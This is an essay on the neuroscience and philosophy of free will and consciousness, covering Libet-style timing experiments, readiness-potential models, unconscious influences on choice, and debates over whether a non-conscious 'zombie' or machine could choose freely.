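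Libet thought that consciousness could still play a role, because the last 200 milliseconds before a movement gave people time to "veto" it after their brains had begun to prepare it. Lau doubts this, since a decision to cancel might have unconscious precursors too. He also points to patients with damage to the parietal cortex who reported becoming aware of their intentions only about 50 milliseconds before they moved. If people needed to be aware of an intention to cancel it, these patients should have had great trouble stopping themselves, but nobody has reported that they did.

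Even if Libet's timings are right, they do not establish the second premise, because a conscious intention can have unconscious causes and still cause the movement. Similarly, if a phone call leads someone to decide to go out, her decision still causes her to go. The philosopher Alfred Mele adds that an urge is not yet an intention. As Shepherd explains, Mele uses reaction-time research to argue that 200 milliseconds is long enough to feel an urge, form an intention to act on it and begin to move as a result.

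In another experiment, Jo and colleagues asked an expert meditator to notice the urge to flex and then wait as long as possible. The readiness potential appeared before the urge as usual, but the meditator delayed the movement for up to three seconds. Shepherd suggests that the readiness potential may prepare the urge, which at least some people are free to reject. One meditator is not much evidence, but the case shows that the movement does not have to follow the urge immediately.

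Soon and colleagues (2013) found much earlier brain activity. They asked people to decide spontaneously whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen, and used brain activity to predict the choice up to four seconds ahead. The predictions were right 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shepherd expects better technology to raise that figure, but he agrees with Mele that the activity may only reflect an early leaning, because a person who is 60 or even 80 per cent likely to add has not yet decided to add.

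### When the feeling of willing and the action come apart

To support the second premise, the sceptic needs evidence that intentions are by-products, which Daniel Wegner claimed to have. In his view, unconscious processes produce both the action and the thought of it, and people infer that they willed the action because the thought came just before it.

His experiment with the shared computer mouse was meant to show that people can feel they willed something they did not do. Participants rated each stop of the cursor from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). When the confederate had influenced the stop, the average rating was 44 if participants had heard the matching word 30 seconds earlier and 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. When the confederate had not influenced the stop, the average was 56. Average ratings could therefore pass the midpoint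 when someone else had influenced the stop, contrary to some reports, but participants were not very confident even about the stops they made themselves.

In a second experiment, participants kept their arms at their sides and looked in a mirror while someone standing behind them put gloved hands through the arm-holes of their smock. Some participants heard instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand" just before the hands made each movement. They rated their control over the hands higher than those who heard nothing did (3.00 compared with 2.05, on a scale from 1 to 7), but neither group felt much in control.

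Wegner also studied the opposite mismatch, in which people act without feeling responsible for what they do. Lau describes an experiment in which participants rested their fingers on two keys while a confederate's fingers lay on top of theirs. They were asked to detect any tiny unconscious movements the confederate made in response to questions and press the matching key on the confederate's behalf. But the confederate could not hear the questions. Participants still answered the easy ones correctly far more often than chance, so the answers must have been their own, yet they gave the confederate a significant share of the credit.

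Anarchic hand, which can follow certain kinds of brain damage, is a more dramatic example. One of the patient's hands may reach for objects or undo buttons that the other hand has just fastened. The movements are skilled and have an obvious goal, but the patient does not intend them and may use the good hand to hold the other one back. So purposeful movement does not always need a conscious intention.

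None of this shows that ordinary intentions have no effect. Shepherd compares the experience of acting to vision, which is usually accurate even though experimenters can distort it. On the models he favours, the brain uses several cues, including prior intentions, motor commands and sensory feedback, to estimate whether it produced a movement. Wegner's experiments removed or faked some of these cues, so mistakes were to be expected. Anarchic hand may even count against the sceptic. Patients find the hand's behaviour alarming because their other movements fit their intentions, and a sceptic who holds that intentions never affect movement has to explain that difference another way.

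### The readiness potential as accumulating noise

Libet assumed that the readiness potential is the brain preparing to act. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed instead that activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down at random, and that a person moves when it crosses a threshold.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, set out the mathematics. In each short interval Δt, the activity *x* changes by

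(*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise.

Here *I* is a constant weak input, such as the participant's general readiness to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls the activity *x* back down as it rises. Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, where the input and the leak balance. In their simulations, *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, so *x* would level off at 0.22, below the threshold of 0.298. The input alone therefore cannot trigger a movement, but it keeps the activity close enough to the threshold for a random upward fluctuation to trigger one.

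The slow build-up then comes from the way researchers average their data. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and look backwards. Since every recording ends with the activity crossing the threshold, the activity must have been rising shortly before, and the average looks like a steady climb. Similar fluctuations that don't lead to movement are left out of the average. On this model, the commitment to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, rather than when the readiness potential begins. The crossing happens at about the time Libet's participants said they felt the urge.

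The model has competitors. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that a process that rises steadily, but at a different speed on each trial, can produce a similar curve. Lau also mentions recordings from monkeys in which single neurons in movement areas fired as early as 2.6 seconds before a spontaneous movement. This firing looks like real preparation, although Gavenas and colleagues say a version of the model with simulated neurons can also reproduce early firing.

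Separate evidence supports a late commitment to act. *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* describes an experiment that compared brain activity before voluntary movements with activity in a matched condition that ended without one. Computer classifiers distinguished the two very well about 100 milliseconds before the movement, but not reliably any earlier. Scalp recordings are crude and might have missed an earlier decision. In *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, a talk on recordings from inside the skull, Maoz says researchers can reliably detect a commitment to act starting about 250 milliseconds before movement, when participants say they are already aware of having decided.

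Schurger's model includes no early unconscious decision of the kind Libet thought he had found, but it does not show that the conscious intention causes the movement. In the model, noise determines the exact timing of the movement, which may seem no better for free will than an unconscious decision. But Libet's participants had no reason to flex at one moment rather than another. Markus Schlosser argues that they could only pick among equivalent options, as a shopper picks one of several identical tins, and that we can learn little about free will from such picking.

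*The relationship between free will and consciousness* (Asma, 2022) refines this point by arguing that an agent chooses, rather than picks, when the difference between the options matters to her. Someone may prefer a purple bag of sweets to a green one with the same contents, but she is only picking, because nothing important depends on which she takes. Someone with no clear preference between a demanding job and an easy one still faces a real choice, because the jobs would lead to different lives. By that standard, the only candidate for a real choice in Libet's experiment is the decision to take part.

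### When intentions become conscious

Recent experiments have tried to avoid the clock by interrupting people before they act. Gavenas and colleagues asked participants to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to move. If the readiness potential marks the start of a conscious intention, it should be stronger before the tones to which participants answered "yes".

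The main analysis, which included 20 people, found no such difference. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A clear build-up appeared when participants pressed the key despite the tone, presumably because the tone came too late for them to stop. Some earlier experiments had mixed these trials with the "yes" trials, and when Gavenas and colleagues did the same, the apparent link between the readiness potential and awareness reappeared.

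Schurger's model fitted their results best with the added assumption that people answer by checking whether the activity rises or falls just *after* the tone. If that is right, the question partly creates the answer, and a "yes" may not mean the person was aware of an intention before being asked.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a more purposeful task. Participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Occasionally a tone sounded between words, and participants had to say whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. The closer the tone came to the expected start of the next word, the more often they said yes. "Yes" became as likely as "no" about 1.1 seconds before the expected start in the first experiment, with 23 people, and about 1.3 seconds before in the second,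 with 28.

These intentions seem to become conscious much earlier than Libet's 200 milliseconds before movement. One explanation, from Matsuhashi and Hallett's model, is that people can, when asked, report an intention well before they would notice it unprompted. Access consciousness depends on availability, so an intention that a person can report when asked may already count as conscious in that sense. The sceptic would then have to explain why free will needs the later, spontaneous awareness.

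The figures are less exact than they look because the tone interrupted the typing, and Huang and colleagues had to estimate when each word would have begun. The margin of error in the first experiment ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. Knowing which word comes next may also differ from intending to type it now. Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found stronger activity resembling the readiness potential before "yes" answers. The studies used different tasks and handled late interruptions differently, and it is not yet clear which difference explains the conflict.

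In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands after a spinal injury. An implant in his motor cortex, the last part of the cortex involved in producing movement, detected his intention to close his hand, and a computer then stimulated his arm muscles to close it. The researchers could therefore separate intention from movement, either by moving his hand when he had not intended it or by blocking a movement he had intended.

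Average firing in the motor cortex began within about 120 milliseconds of the time he gave for his intention to move. That fits the idea that people become aware of an intention when the brain is ready to carry it out. But the computer, using the whole pattern of activity, distinguished intended from unintended movements about 1.1 seconds before the hand moved, while he typically dated his intention to only 0.6 seconds before. Some trace of the intention therefore came before his awareness of it, as Libet would have predicted.

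He also dated his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when the researchers blocked the movement than when his hand closed. He was a single patient with years of practice on the device, and he misjudged the timing of his own movements by almost half a second, so other people may differ. But like Lau's experiment with magnetic pulses, the result suggests that people's reports of when they intended something depend partly on later events.

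These experiments do not support the second premise well. Their results conflict on when intentions become conscious, and most of their measurements are of what accompanies an intention. To show that an intention plays no part in causing an action, researchers would have to remove the intention, keep everything else the same, and see whether the person still acts.

### Intentions formed in advance

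Even if the sceptic is right about proximal intentions, the argument still needs its first premise to say that free will requires conscious *proximal* intentions, which is much less plausible than it sounds. Mele points out that people also act on conscious distal intentions. Libet's participants had listened to the instructions and agreed to flex their wrists from time to time, and this very probably had something to do with their flexing. *The performance of mind* likewise argues that they had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Lau sets such general plans aside because his subject is the immediate urge, but a defender of free will need not.

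Mele's best evidence comes from what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "whenever situation X arises, I will do Y". If a man resolves to collect his prescription when he passes the chemist, and then does so, his conscious resolution very probably helped cause the action. Roy Baumeister and colleagues similarly hold that consciousness may be badly suited to controlling movements directly but is essential for planning a trip or choosing a house.

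Schlosser objects that "very probably" is not enough. Distal intentions may also have unconscious precursors, and studies of consumer choice have found brain activity that precedes them. If that activity is specific to the later action and sufficient to produce both the intention and the behaviour, the conscious agent could still be watching a process that had already begun.

One might answer that some intentions require more of the agent than others. Mele distinguishes intentions that people passively acquire from those they actively form. A cyclist who sees a red light acquires the intention to stop without thinking about it. If she finds she has a flat tyre, she has to decide whether to mend it, take the bus or work from home.

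Marc Slors thinks that even making up one's mind does not always give consciousness a role in what one does. A person choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream may only be finding out which she already wanted. But to plan a flight, she has to combine the timetable, the time of her appointment, and her dislike of early mornings, and no existing urge determines which flight to choose. Slors concludes that the resulting intention would not exist without conscious reflection, so consciousness must have contributed to whatever she does because of that intention.

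This is a good reply to Schlosser if people can combine such information only consciously. Asma accepts that assumption for the sake of argument but notes some reasons to doubt it. A chess master may see the right move at once, and an experienced teacher may answer a morally difficult question without pausing to think. In both cases the person seems to be aware only of the result. Slors would need evidence that planning a flight differs from these cases.

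Schlosser describes only how conscious intentions could be causally idle. His objection stops their defenders from claiming certainty, but it does not establish the sceptic's second premise, that these intentions are in fact idle. That premise requires evidence that the unconscious precursors would have been sufficient to produce the action without them.

### Whether causation is the right test

Asma thinks both sides are asking the wrong question, because they assume that consciousness matters to free will by being one of the causes of an action. She argues that being caused by a conscious intention is not enough to put an action under a person's control, and that people can control what they do without consciously forming an intention.

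Her argument against sufficiency uses an example from Donald Davidson. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight. The thought of what he is about to do unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His conscious intention caused the movement he intended, but the movement happened to him and was not his action.

Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains. Those who analyse action in terms of causes usually reply that the intention must cause the movement "in the right way", but Asma says that none of them has managed to explain what the right way is. Slors's proposal does not help, because the problem is how the intention causes the movement, and the climber's hand could slip in the same way after an hour of careful reflection.

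The example shows that answering the sceptic would not be enough to explain free will. Even if an experiment proved that conscious intentions cause movements, we would still need to know what the climber lacks. But the example does not refute the sceptic's first premise, which is only that free will requires causation by a conscious intention.

Asma returns to the cyclist to argue that conscious intentions need not cause free actions. The cyclist stops at a red light for a reason, although she has not deliberated. She may have decided one morning to cycle to work instead of taking the metro. It would be strange if she determined her own action on that first morning but not on the fifth, when she already knew what she wanted to do. That would mean people were in charge of their actions only when they were unsure what to do.

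Deliberation also doesn't seem necessary for being able to do otherwise. Someone who sees rain and takes an umbrella could have left it at home, even if she never considered doing so. Asma thinks what matters is whether she *could* have stopped to reflect. This view resembles Woodward's counterfactual view.

These examples count strongly against Slors's requirement if one treats it as a condition of free will, which Slors does not clearly do. They are weaker against the first premise as the sceptic states it, because the cyclist may have consciously intended to stop even though she did not deliberate. Refuting that premise requires a free action that no conscious intention caused, and the basketball player's pass and the driver's habitual signalling are better candidates. Anyone who counts those as free should reject the premise.

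Asma also offers an explanation of why the debate took this form. Schlosser and Slors want to be certain that consciousness made a difference, and she asks who is supposed to be certain. To a neuroscientist, the cyclist's stop looks like the end of a process that began with a red light, so only a new intention seems to prove that the cyclist did anything. Asma prefers to start with agents' own understanding of what they are doing and why.

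### Unconscious influences and degrees of freedom

Research on unconscious influences may matter more to free will than research on the timing of intentions. *Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, 2022) describes a voter who changes her mind in the polling booth after several minutes' thought, then learns that the shape of the candidates' faces, or the position of their names on the ballot paper, partly explains her decision. Her conscious intention may well have caused her vote. The case is still troubling because something she would never accept as a reason helped to produce that intention.

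Mudrik and colleagues classified about 60 papers on such influences according to what participants were unaware of. In most of them, participants knew about the influencing factor and about their choice, but not that the factor had affected the choice. A shopper may know that a snack was in the middle of the display and that she picked it, without realising that she picked it because of its position. Fewer experiments hid the factor itself, for example by flashing a word too briefly for people to see.

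Many of these findings are doubtful, and Mudrik and colleagues discuss them mainly to ask what they would mean if they were true. Two large projects, with 23 and 36 laboratories and more than 5,000 participants between them, failed to reproduce the central finding that self-control runs out with use. Replications of "anchoring", in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, found much smaller effects than the original experiments. The study of Israeli parole judges that Caruso relied on has another explanation, because prisoners with a lawyer went first in each session. Researchers using hidden stimuli have not always checked properly whether participants failed to see them.

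If some of the effects are real, Mudrik and colleagues think they could reduce freedom by weakening either a person's responsiveness to reasons or her control over her choices, both of which come in degrees. A judge whose sentence partly depends on the defendant's race may also be responding to how dangerous he is. She is less free than an unbiased judge, but she can still respond to reasons. To show that nobody has free will, researchers would have to show that people *never* respond to reasons or control what they do, and no experiment comes close to showing that.

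This verdict is more lenient than that of Levy, who would excuse the judge for the racism of her sentence if she was unaware of it. But Mudrik and colleagues do not say how much responsiveness is enough, and some influences are large. Shepherd, who finds little threat in the work of Libet and Wegner, takes such influences more seriously. In an experiment he describes, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went to help before the recording ended. Of those who thought five others were listening, 31 per cent did. The number of listeners might be a reason to leave helping to somebody else, but probably few of those who did not help would have given it as their reason.

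Mudrik and colleagues also describe two findings that would each show that a particular choice was unfree. One is that a hidden stimulus made people choose against their conscious preferences in a matter they cared about, and that they could not resist it even after learning of it. The other is that people kept taking the middle product even when they knew about the bias and had a good reason to avoid it. The evidence so far does not fit either description. The strongest effects of hidden stimuli are on arbitrary choices, such as which of two buttons to press, and in at least one experiment people who knew about the hidden stimulus could overcome its influence.

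## Whether a being with no experiences could choose freely

Levy's thesis and most experiments on intention concern the information a person can use. They leave open whether she must also have experiences to choose freely. The example of a philosophical zombie, which functions exactly as a person does but feels nothing, lets us consider that question separately.

Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad because her father is ill. She weighs the salary against the thought of him alone in hospital, argues about it with her sister and finally writes to decline. Her zombie twin has no experiences, but its father is also ill and it goes through the same steps. It can report its reasons, remember its promises and compare the two futures, and it would take the job if its father recovered. If its decision is as free as the woman's, free will does not require experience.

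Unlike a sleepwalker, the zombie twin connects what it is doing with its plans and values, so doubts about whether sleepwalkers act freely give us little reason to doubt that zombies could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines zombies as exactly like people in every physical respect but without conscious experience. Philosophers mostly use them to argue against physicalism, because if such beings are possible, experience must be something beyond the physical. For a question about free will, it is enough to imagine a being that functions as people do, perhaps with a body made of different materials. Madva (2019) notes in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that such a being seems easier to conceive than a physical duplicate. Polger and Flanagan (1995) call the claim that it need not be conscious "conscious inessentialism". They find the claim credible and ask why evolution nevertheless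 produced creatures that feel.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that zombies make sense. If they are right, anything that functions as we do also has experiences, and so does every free agent like us. We would still have to ask whether such agents' choices are free because of their experiences or because of how they function.

### The case for a free zombie

The philosopher Christian List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the twin could be free. In his view, an agent has free will if it acts on its beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. An observer can check these conditions by asking what best explains the agent's behaviour, whereas consciousness is a matter of what things are like from the inside. List concludes that neither free will nor consciousness implies the other, because the twin could meet all his conditions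 without feeling anything, and a passive "experience machine" could have feelings without ever choosing.

List also separates free will from the experience of it, since someone could feel free without being free. But Galen Strawson has suggested that an agent with no sense of being free would not be free. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, find that hard to explain. If the sense of freedom affects what people do, it is unclear what an agent who behaved the same way without it would lack. If it has no effects, it is even less clear how it could make anyone free.

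List's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of free will. He deliberately builds as few assumptions as possible into his concepts. Some philosophers think that acting on beliefs and goals requires consciousness, and List admits that if they are right, free will requires it too. He also thinks moral responsibility requires more than free will, because it takes a capacity for moral thought that other animals arguably lack. Someone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires could agree that the twin makes choices in List's sense and still doubt that it has free will.

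Levy uses zombies to argue directly about responsibility. Madva sets out his argument like this:

1. Zombies have no felt experience.
2. Zombies can do everything that people can do.
3. People can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility.
4. So zombies can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility.
5. So moral responsibility does not require felt experience.

Levy thinks nobody is responsible, so he assumes premise 3 only to work out what responsibility would involve. Madva objects that premise 2 begs the question. People feel guilty when they hurt someone, while a zombie only behaves as if it did. If feeling guilty counts as something people "do", zombies cannot do everything people can. If it does not, anyone who thinks responsibility involves such feelings will reject premise 3. So the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who does not already accept its conclusion.

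Clark, in *Experience and Autonomy*, gives a reason to think that feeling makes no difference. He argues that the brain processes that accompany experience guide behaviour, and that we can explain behaviour without mentioning the experience itself. People hold one another responsible because they can foresee consequences, adapt to new situations and correct themselves. Young children lack these abilities, so we do not hold them responsible, even though they have experiences. Clark adds that to make a sufficiently sophisticated robot behave acceptably, we would have to hold it responsible by rewarding and punishing it, whether or not it felt anything.

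The example of children shows that experience is not enough for responsibility, but not that responsibility is possible without it. The example of the robot shows only that rewards and punishments could be useful. A trainer rewards a dog for the same reason, without supposing that the dog deserves praise or blame as a person does.

Anyone who denies that the twin is free has to name something the woman has because she feels that the twin could not get by functioning the way the woman does.

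### Whether anything matters to a being that cannot feel

Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the twin lacks the capacity to care. They argue that an agent is free only if things matter to it, and that things matter only to a being that can feel pleased or upset by how they turn out. The woman will be relieved if her father recovers and will grieve if he dies, and she can foresee those feelings when she decides. None of this is true of the twin, so Nahmias and colleagues think that it would not really care what it decided and would lack free will.

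They draw on Harry Frankfurt, who held that free agents guide their conduct by what they care about, and on Chandra Sripada's detailed account of caring. According to Sripada, people want what they care about for its own sake, and many of their other desires serve it. They also want to go on caring, and would feel a loss if they stopped. Their emotions depend on how the things they care about are faring. If Paul cares about children in Sudan, bad news about them will tend to make him sad or even despairing.

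The weakest premise is that nothing can matter to a being without feelings. Most of Sripada's account describes what caring does in a person's mind, and the twin has states that do the same things. It wants the father to recover for his own sake, arranges its other plans around him and resists suggestions that it stop worrying. Nahmias and colleagues can say that this only imitates caring, because real caring consists partly of feeling. But they then have to explain why free choice requires the feeling, when the twin's states already affect its decisions in every way that caring would.

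Feeling matters more clearly to a being's welfare than to its freedom. If the twin feels nothing, nothing can hurt it, and there would be no reason to pity it for giving up the job. But that does not show that the decision was not up to the twin. The argument that freedom requires feeling is more persuasive on a deep-self view, because an action can express an agent's values only if the agent has some. Even then, one would still have to show that a zombie's settled priorities are not values.

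Emotional numbness suggests that feeling is even less closely connected with free choice. After a bereavement, a man might feel nothing for months and still get up every morning to look after his children, because he has decided that he should. His choice seems free, even though he lacks the feelings that, according to Nahmias and colleagues, make his children matter to him. He is not a counterexample to their view, because they require only the capacity to feel, which he has presumably not lost.

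Madva also starts from emotion but focuses on blame. He follows P. F. Strawson, who connected responsibility with the reactive attitudes, and he thinks those attitudes are partly felt. He finds it absurd to praise or blame someone wholeheartedly while certain that she could never feel anything in response. He also doubts that a zombie would have the standing to blame anyone else. It might shout that it will never forgive you, but it would feel no anger. He grants that a zombie's accusations would be as accurate as ours, since it would pick out the same wrongs.

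This fits the way people use blame, which is often to make someone feel guilty. But people can also blame someone to get an apology, an explanation or a change of behaviour, and the twin could provide all of these. Madva's argument is also mainly about responsibility, so someone could accept that blaming the twin would be pointless or out of place and still think that the twin controlled its choice.

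### Whether moral choice takes knowledge of pain

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no being could be a moral agent without sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She accepts that a being without feelings, or "moral zombie", could give to charity or betray a friend. But a hurricane can also do great harm, and nobody thinks it is an agent. She therefore focuses on whether a moral zombie could act for moral reasons.

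Véliz goes through eight meanings of "autonomy" that Nomy Arpaly distinguished. Most of them have little to do with moral agency. For example, a tornado is autonomous in the sense that it needs no help. The two meanings she considers relevant are governing oneself and responding to reasons. She thinks that both require values, and that a being without feelings can't value anything. Its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

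Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She argues that the person's difficulty is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons.

The robot is a poor substitute for a zombie, because a zombie can be persuaded. The woman's sister could persuade the twin to take the job by pointing out that their father would hate to hold the twin back, and the twin would consider this as carefully as the woman would. Even for existing machines, the contrast between persuading and programming is less clear than it was in 2021, because people now routinely change what language models do by giving them considerations in ordinary language. Véliz could answer that neither the model nor the twin responds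 to these considerations *as* reasons, but her argument has to establish this.

Véliz's most questionable premise is that one must have felt pain to understand what is wrong with causing it. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that she should not break another person's arm. Véliz could reply, correctly, that such a person knows other kinds of suffering. But many wrongs need not involve suffering. If a man promises a dying friend that he will burn her diaries and then reads them, he wrongs her, although she will never know. A zombie could understand what a promise is and that the man broke his. Its understanding of cruelty might be incomplete, but it could still understand other moral reasons.

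Nahmias and colleagues mention that Shepherd and Levy have briefly considered a similar idea. On this idea, responsible agents need moral knowledge, and perhaps they can get it only by consciously appreciating that pleasure is good and pain is bad. This seems to conflict with Levy's view that zombies could meet the conditions of responsibility.

Even if Véliz is right about moral agency, free will may require less than moral agency does. Many choices have no moral stakes, such as whether to study history or chemistry. A being that could not grasp moral reasons might still respond to the reasons that bear on those choices. To rule that out, one would have to show that a zombie cannot respond to reasons of any kind.

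### Whether a zombie could act for a reason

John Searle and Declan Smithies defend views with that consequence. The woman declines the job because she believes that her father is ill and wants to be near him. Her belief and desire are *about* something, or, as philosophers say, they have intentional content. According to Searle's "Connection Principle", as Woodward explains it, every state with such content is conscious or potentially conscious. A potentially conscious state is a capacity to bring about a conscious one. Smithies holds that to believe something is to be capable of consciously judging it true in certain circumstances.

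Searle can therefore allow that the woman still believes her father is ill when she is asleep or thinking about something else, because she could bring the belief to mind. The twin could not do so in the required sense, because nothing ever becomes conscious for it. If consciousness here means felt experience, the twin has no beliefs or desires and never acts for a reason, however well it argues with the sister. It would then fail List's requirement that a free agent act on beliefs and goals.

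Woodward reports three arguments for the principle:

- Content has to be content *for* someone, so the idea of content that no subject could ever be presented with makes no sense.
- Without consciousness, nothing settles exactly what a state is about. Suppose that horses trigger a certain brain state, but cows on dark nights trigger it too. The state could mean "horse", or it could mean "horse or cow on a dark night".
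- Theories that explain content without consciousness apply too widely, and imply that things such as tornadoes and toilets have states with content.

The principle is the weak point. Woodward says it has failed to convince most philosophers of mind, because people doing both everyday and scientific psychology freely refer to unconscious states that have content but no essential connection to consciousness. For example, researchers describe early stages of vision as representing edges and distances, though nobody can bring those stages to mind. Searle can reply that such descriptions are only figures of speech. But the second argument also needs an account of how experience settles what a thought is about. If a cow on a dark night looks exactly like a horse, its appearance does not obviously settle whether the viewer's thought is about horses alone.

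Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, recommends Smithies's view as an option for philosophers who explain free will by reasons-responsiveness. They could then say that free will requires consciousness even if consciousness has no special function in the brain, because nothing would count as weighing reasons without consciousness. This connection would be much stronger than the one Baumeister and others propose, which is that people need consciousness for planning.

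### Whether a zombie could cause anything

Supporters of integrated information theory make the most ambitious argument against a free zombie. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that a being without experiences does not, strictly speaking, cause what it does.

Their theory starts from experience and works towards the brain. They claim that every experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to match these features. To exist physically, in their view, is to have cause–effect power, which means being able to "take and make a difference". Four definitions follow:

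- *Integrated information* (φ) measures how far a system's power over its own states depends on its being one system. To find it, one divides the system where the division matters least and works out how much power is lost. If nothing is lost, φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts.
- A *complex* is a set of units with more integrated information than any other set that overlaps with it.
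- A *Φ-structure* is the whole pattern of causes and effects that the units of a complex specify, separately and in combination. Tononi and colleagues identify an experience with such a structure. Adding up the integrated information of its components gives Φ, the amount of consciousness.
- An *intrinsic entity* is a complex together with its structure, and it exists for itself. Things such as rocks and bodies exist only for an observer, and Tononi and colleagues call them *extrinsic entities*.

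Their argument about free will then goes roughly as follows:

1. Only intrinsic entities exist in the full sense.
2. Only what exists in the full sense can cause anything in the full sense.
3. A conscious person is an intrinsic entity, and her reasons and decisions are parts of the structure of her experience.
4. A conventional digital computer is not an intrinsic entity, whatever it is simulating.
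5. So her decisions can cause her actions, but a computer that functioned as she does could not cause anything in the full sense.

The argument also counters the worry that neurons cause all of a person's behaviour and leave nothing for the person to cause. Two complexes cannot share the same units, so the neurons that make up the person's complex do not also exist in the full sense and do not compete with her as causes. Someone might still be able to predict her behaviour from her neurons, but that would not make the neurons its cause. Suppose that one push starts two identical rows of dominoes falling. An observer who sees a domino fall in one row can predict what will happen in both, but that domino causes a fall only in its own row.

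To support premise 4, Tononi and colleagues compare a system of four logic gates with a functionally equivalent computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The small system is a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into tiny complexes unrelated to what it is simulating. The theory therefore allows zombies that are functionally like us but run on ordinary computers. It rules out zombies that are physically identical to us, because a physical duplicate would have the same structure and therefore the same experience. Tononi and colleagues leave aside quantum computers and computers built to resemble the brain.

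They do not think consciousness is enough for free will. A driver on an empty road may be conscious and in control of the car while she listens to music, but she is not exercising free will if no alternative occurs to her. To exercise it, she must also consider reasons, make a decision and carry it out.

Premise 2 is the hardest to accept. If a rock rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car, most people would say that the rock caused the damage. Tononi and colleagues call this "dust causing dust", because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. They accept that the rock can still be called a cause in a lesser sense. But in that sense, a computer simulating the woman could also cause a letter to be sent, and its internal states could explain why it declined the job. Tononi and colleagues therefore need to show that free will requires causation in their stronger sense. Their main reason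 is that otherwise a person's neurons would cause the choice instead of the person. Someone who doesn't think that neurons threaten free will has little reason to accept this requirement.

The argument also depends on a theory that is uncertain. One of the theory's main predictions failed in the Cogitate Consortium's experiment, although the experiment did not test the theory's claims about existence or causation. List notes that most philosophers treat free will and consciousness as separate subjects, and cites Tononi and colleagues as an exception.

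### Experiments on free will without awareness or feeling

Since philosophers disagree so much about zombies, some researchers have asked what other people think. Shepherd ran three online experiments in which participants read a story and rated how much they agreed that someone had acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 (least) to 6 (most).

In the first experiment, 166 people read about Jim, who is not conscious of anything on his right side but can still respond accurately to what is there. He loses $100 to Larry at darts. Larry then creeps up and sneers at him, and Jim punches Larry on the nose. Some participants read that Larry was on the side Jim could consciously see, and others that he was on the blind side. Shepherd also varied Jim's character, making him proud of being violent in some versions and a committed pacifist in others.

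When Jim consciously saw Larry, the average rating was 5.64 for the violent Jim and 5.06 for the peaceful one. When he did not, the averages were 4.17 and 4.21. Awareness made a significant difference, but character did not. However, 40 of the 99 people who read the blind-side version thought Jim was aware of punching Larry, and their average rating was higher than the others' (4.68 compared with 3.85). Shepherd had therefore failed to remove awareness from the story for many of these readers.

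For the next experiment, with 144 people, Shepherd gave Jim a left hand that acts without his conscious control, as in anarchic hand. When Jim punched Larry with his right hand, the average rating was 5.80 for the violent Jim and 5.37 for the peaceful one. When the left hand threw the punch, the averages fell to 2.91 and 2.14. Character made a difference this time, but much less than conscious control did. Participants also tended to blame the violent Jim for what his left hand did, though they did not think he had acted freely. Shepherd suspects they wanted to blame him because he was unpleasant.

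These results suggest that people care more about conscious control than about whether an action fits someone's character. We can learn little from them about zombies, because Jim is a conscious person in every version. When he is unaware of Larry or can't control his hand, he lacks information or a means of using it, as well as an experience.

Shepherd's remaining experiment, with 179 people, came closer to the zombie test. Participants read about humanoid machines that look, talk and act just like people. One of them, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of this. The average free-will rating was 4.98 for the conscious machines and 2.97 for the others. Whether Sal returned or stole the wallet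 made no difference to the ratings.

Of the 94 participants who read about the non-conscious machine, 68 agreed at least slightly that Sal could behave just like a human being without being conscious. The rest may have been rating a being they could not coherently imagine. A more serious problem is that the two descriptions differed in more than feeling. People who read that Sal does not "consciously deliberate" may have concluded that Sal does not deliberate at all, and denied Sal free will for that reason. The twin in the original thought experiment does deliberate, at least in the sense that it compares its options and changes its mind.

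### Emotions, sensations and the robot studies

Nahmias and colleagues ran two further studies to find out which part of consciousness matters to people. For the first, they recruited 373 students and kept 324. The students read about either robots or humans who did things like apologise for spilling water, free a trapped dog and hesitate between two cereals. They rated the robots lower than the humans on free will, responsibility, emotion, sensation and reasoning, even though the robots behaved in the same way. Their ratings of the robots were mostly near the middle of the scale, which suggests that they were unsure. It made no difference whether the robots had learned how to behave or been programmed with all the necessary knowledge.

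Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences also thought them freer. But the students were not randomly assigned that belief. Someone inclined to see robots as similar to people may think they have both experiences and free will without thinking that one depends on the other.

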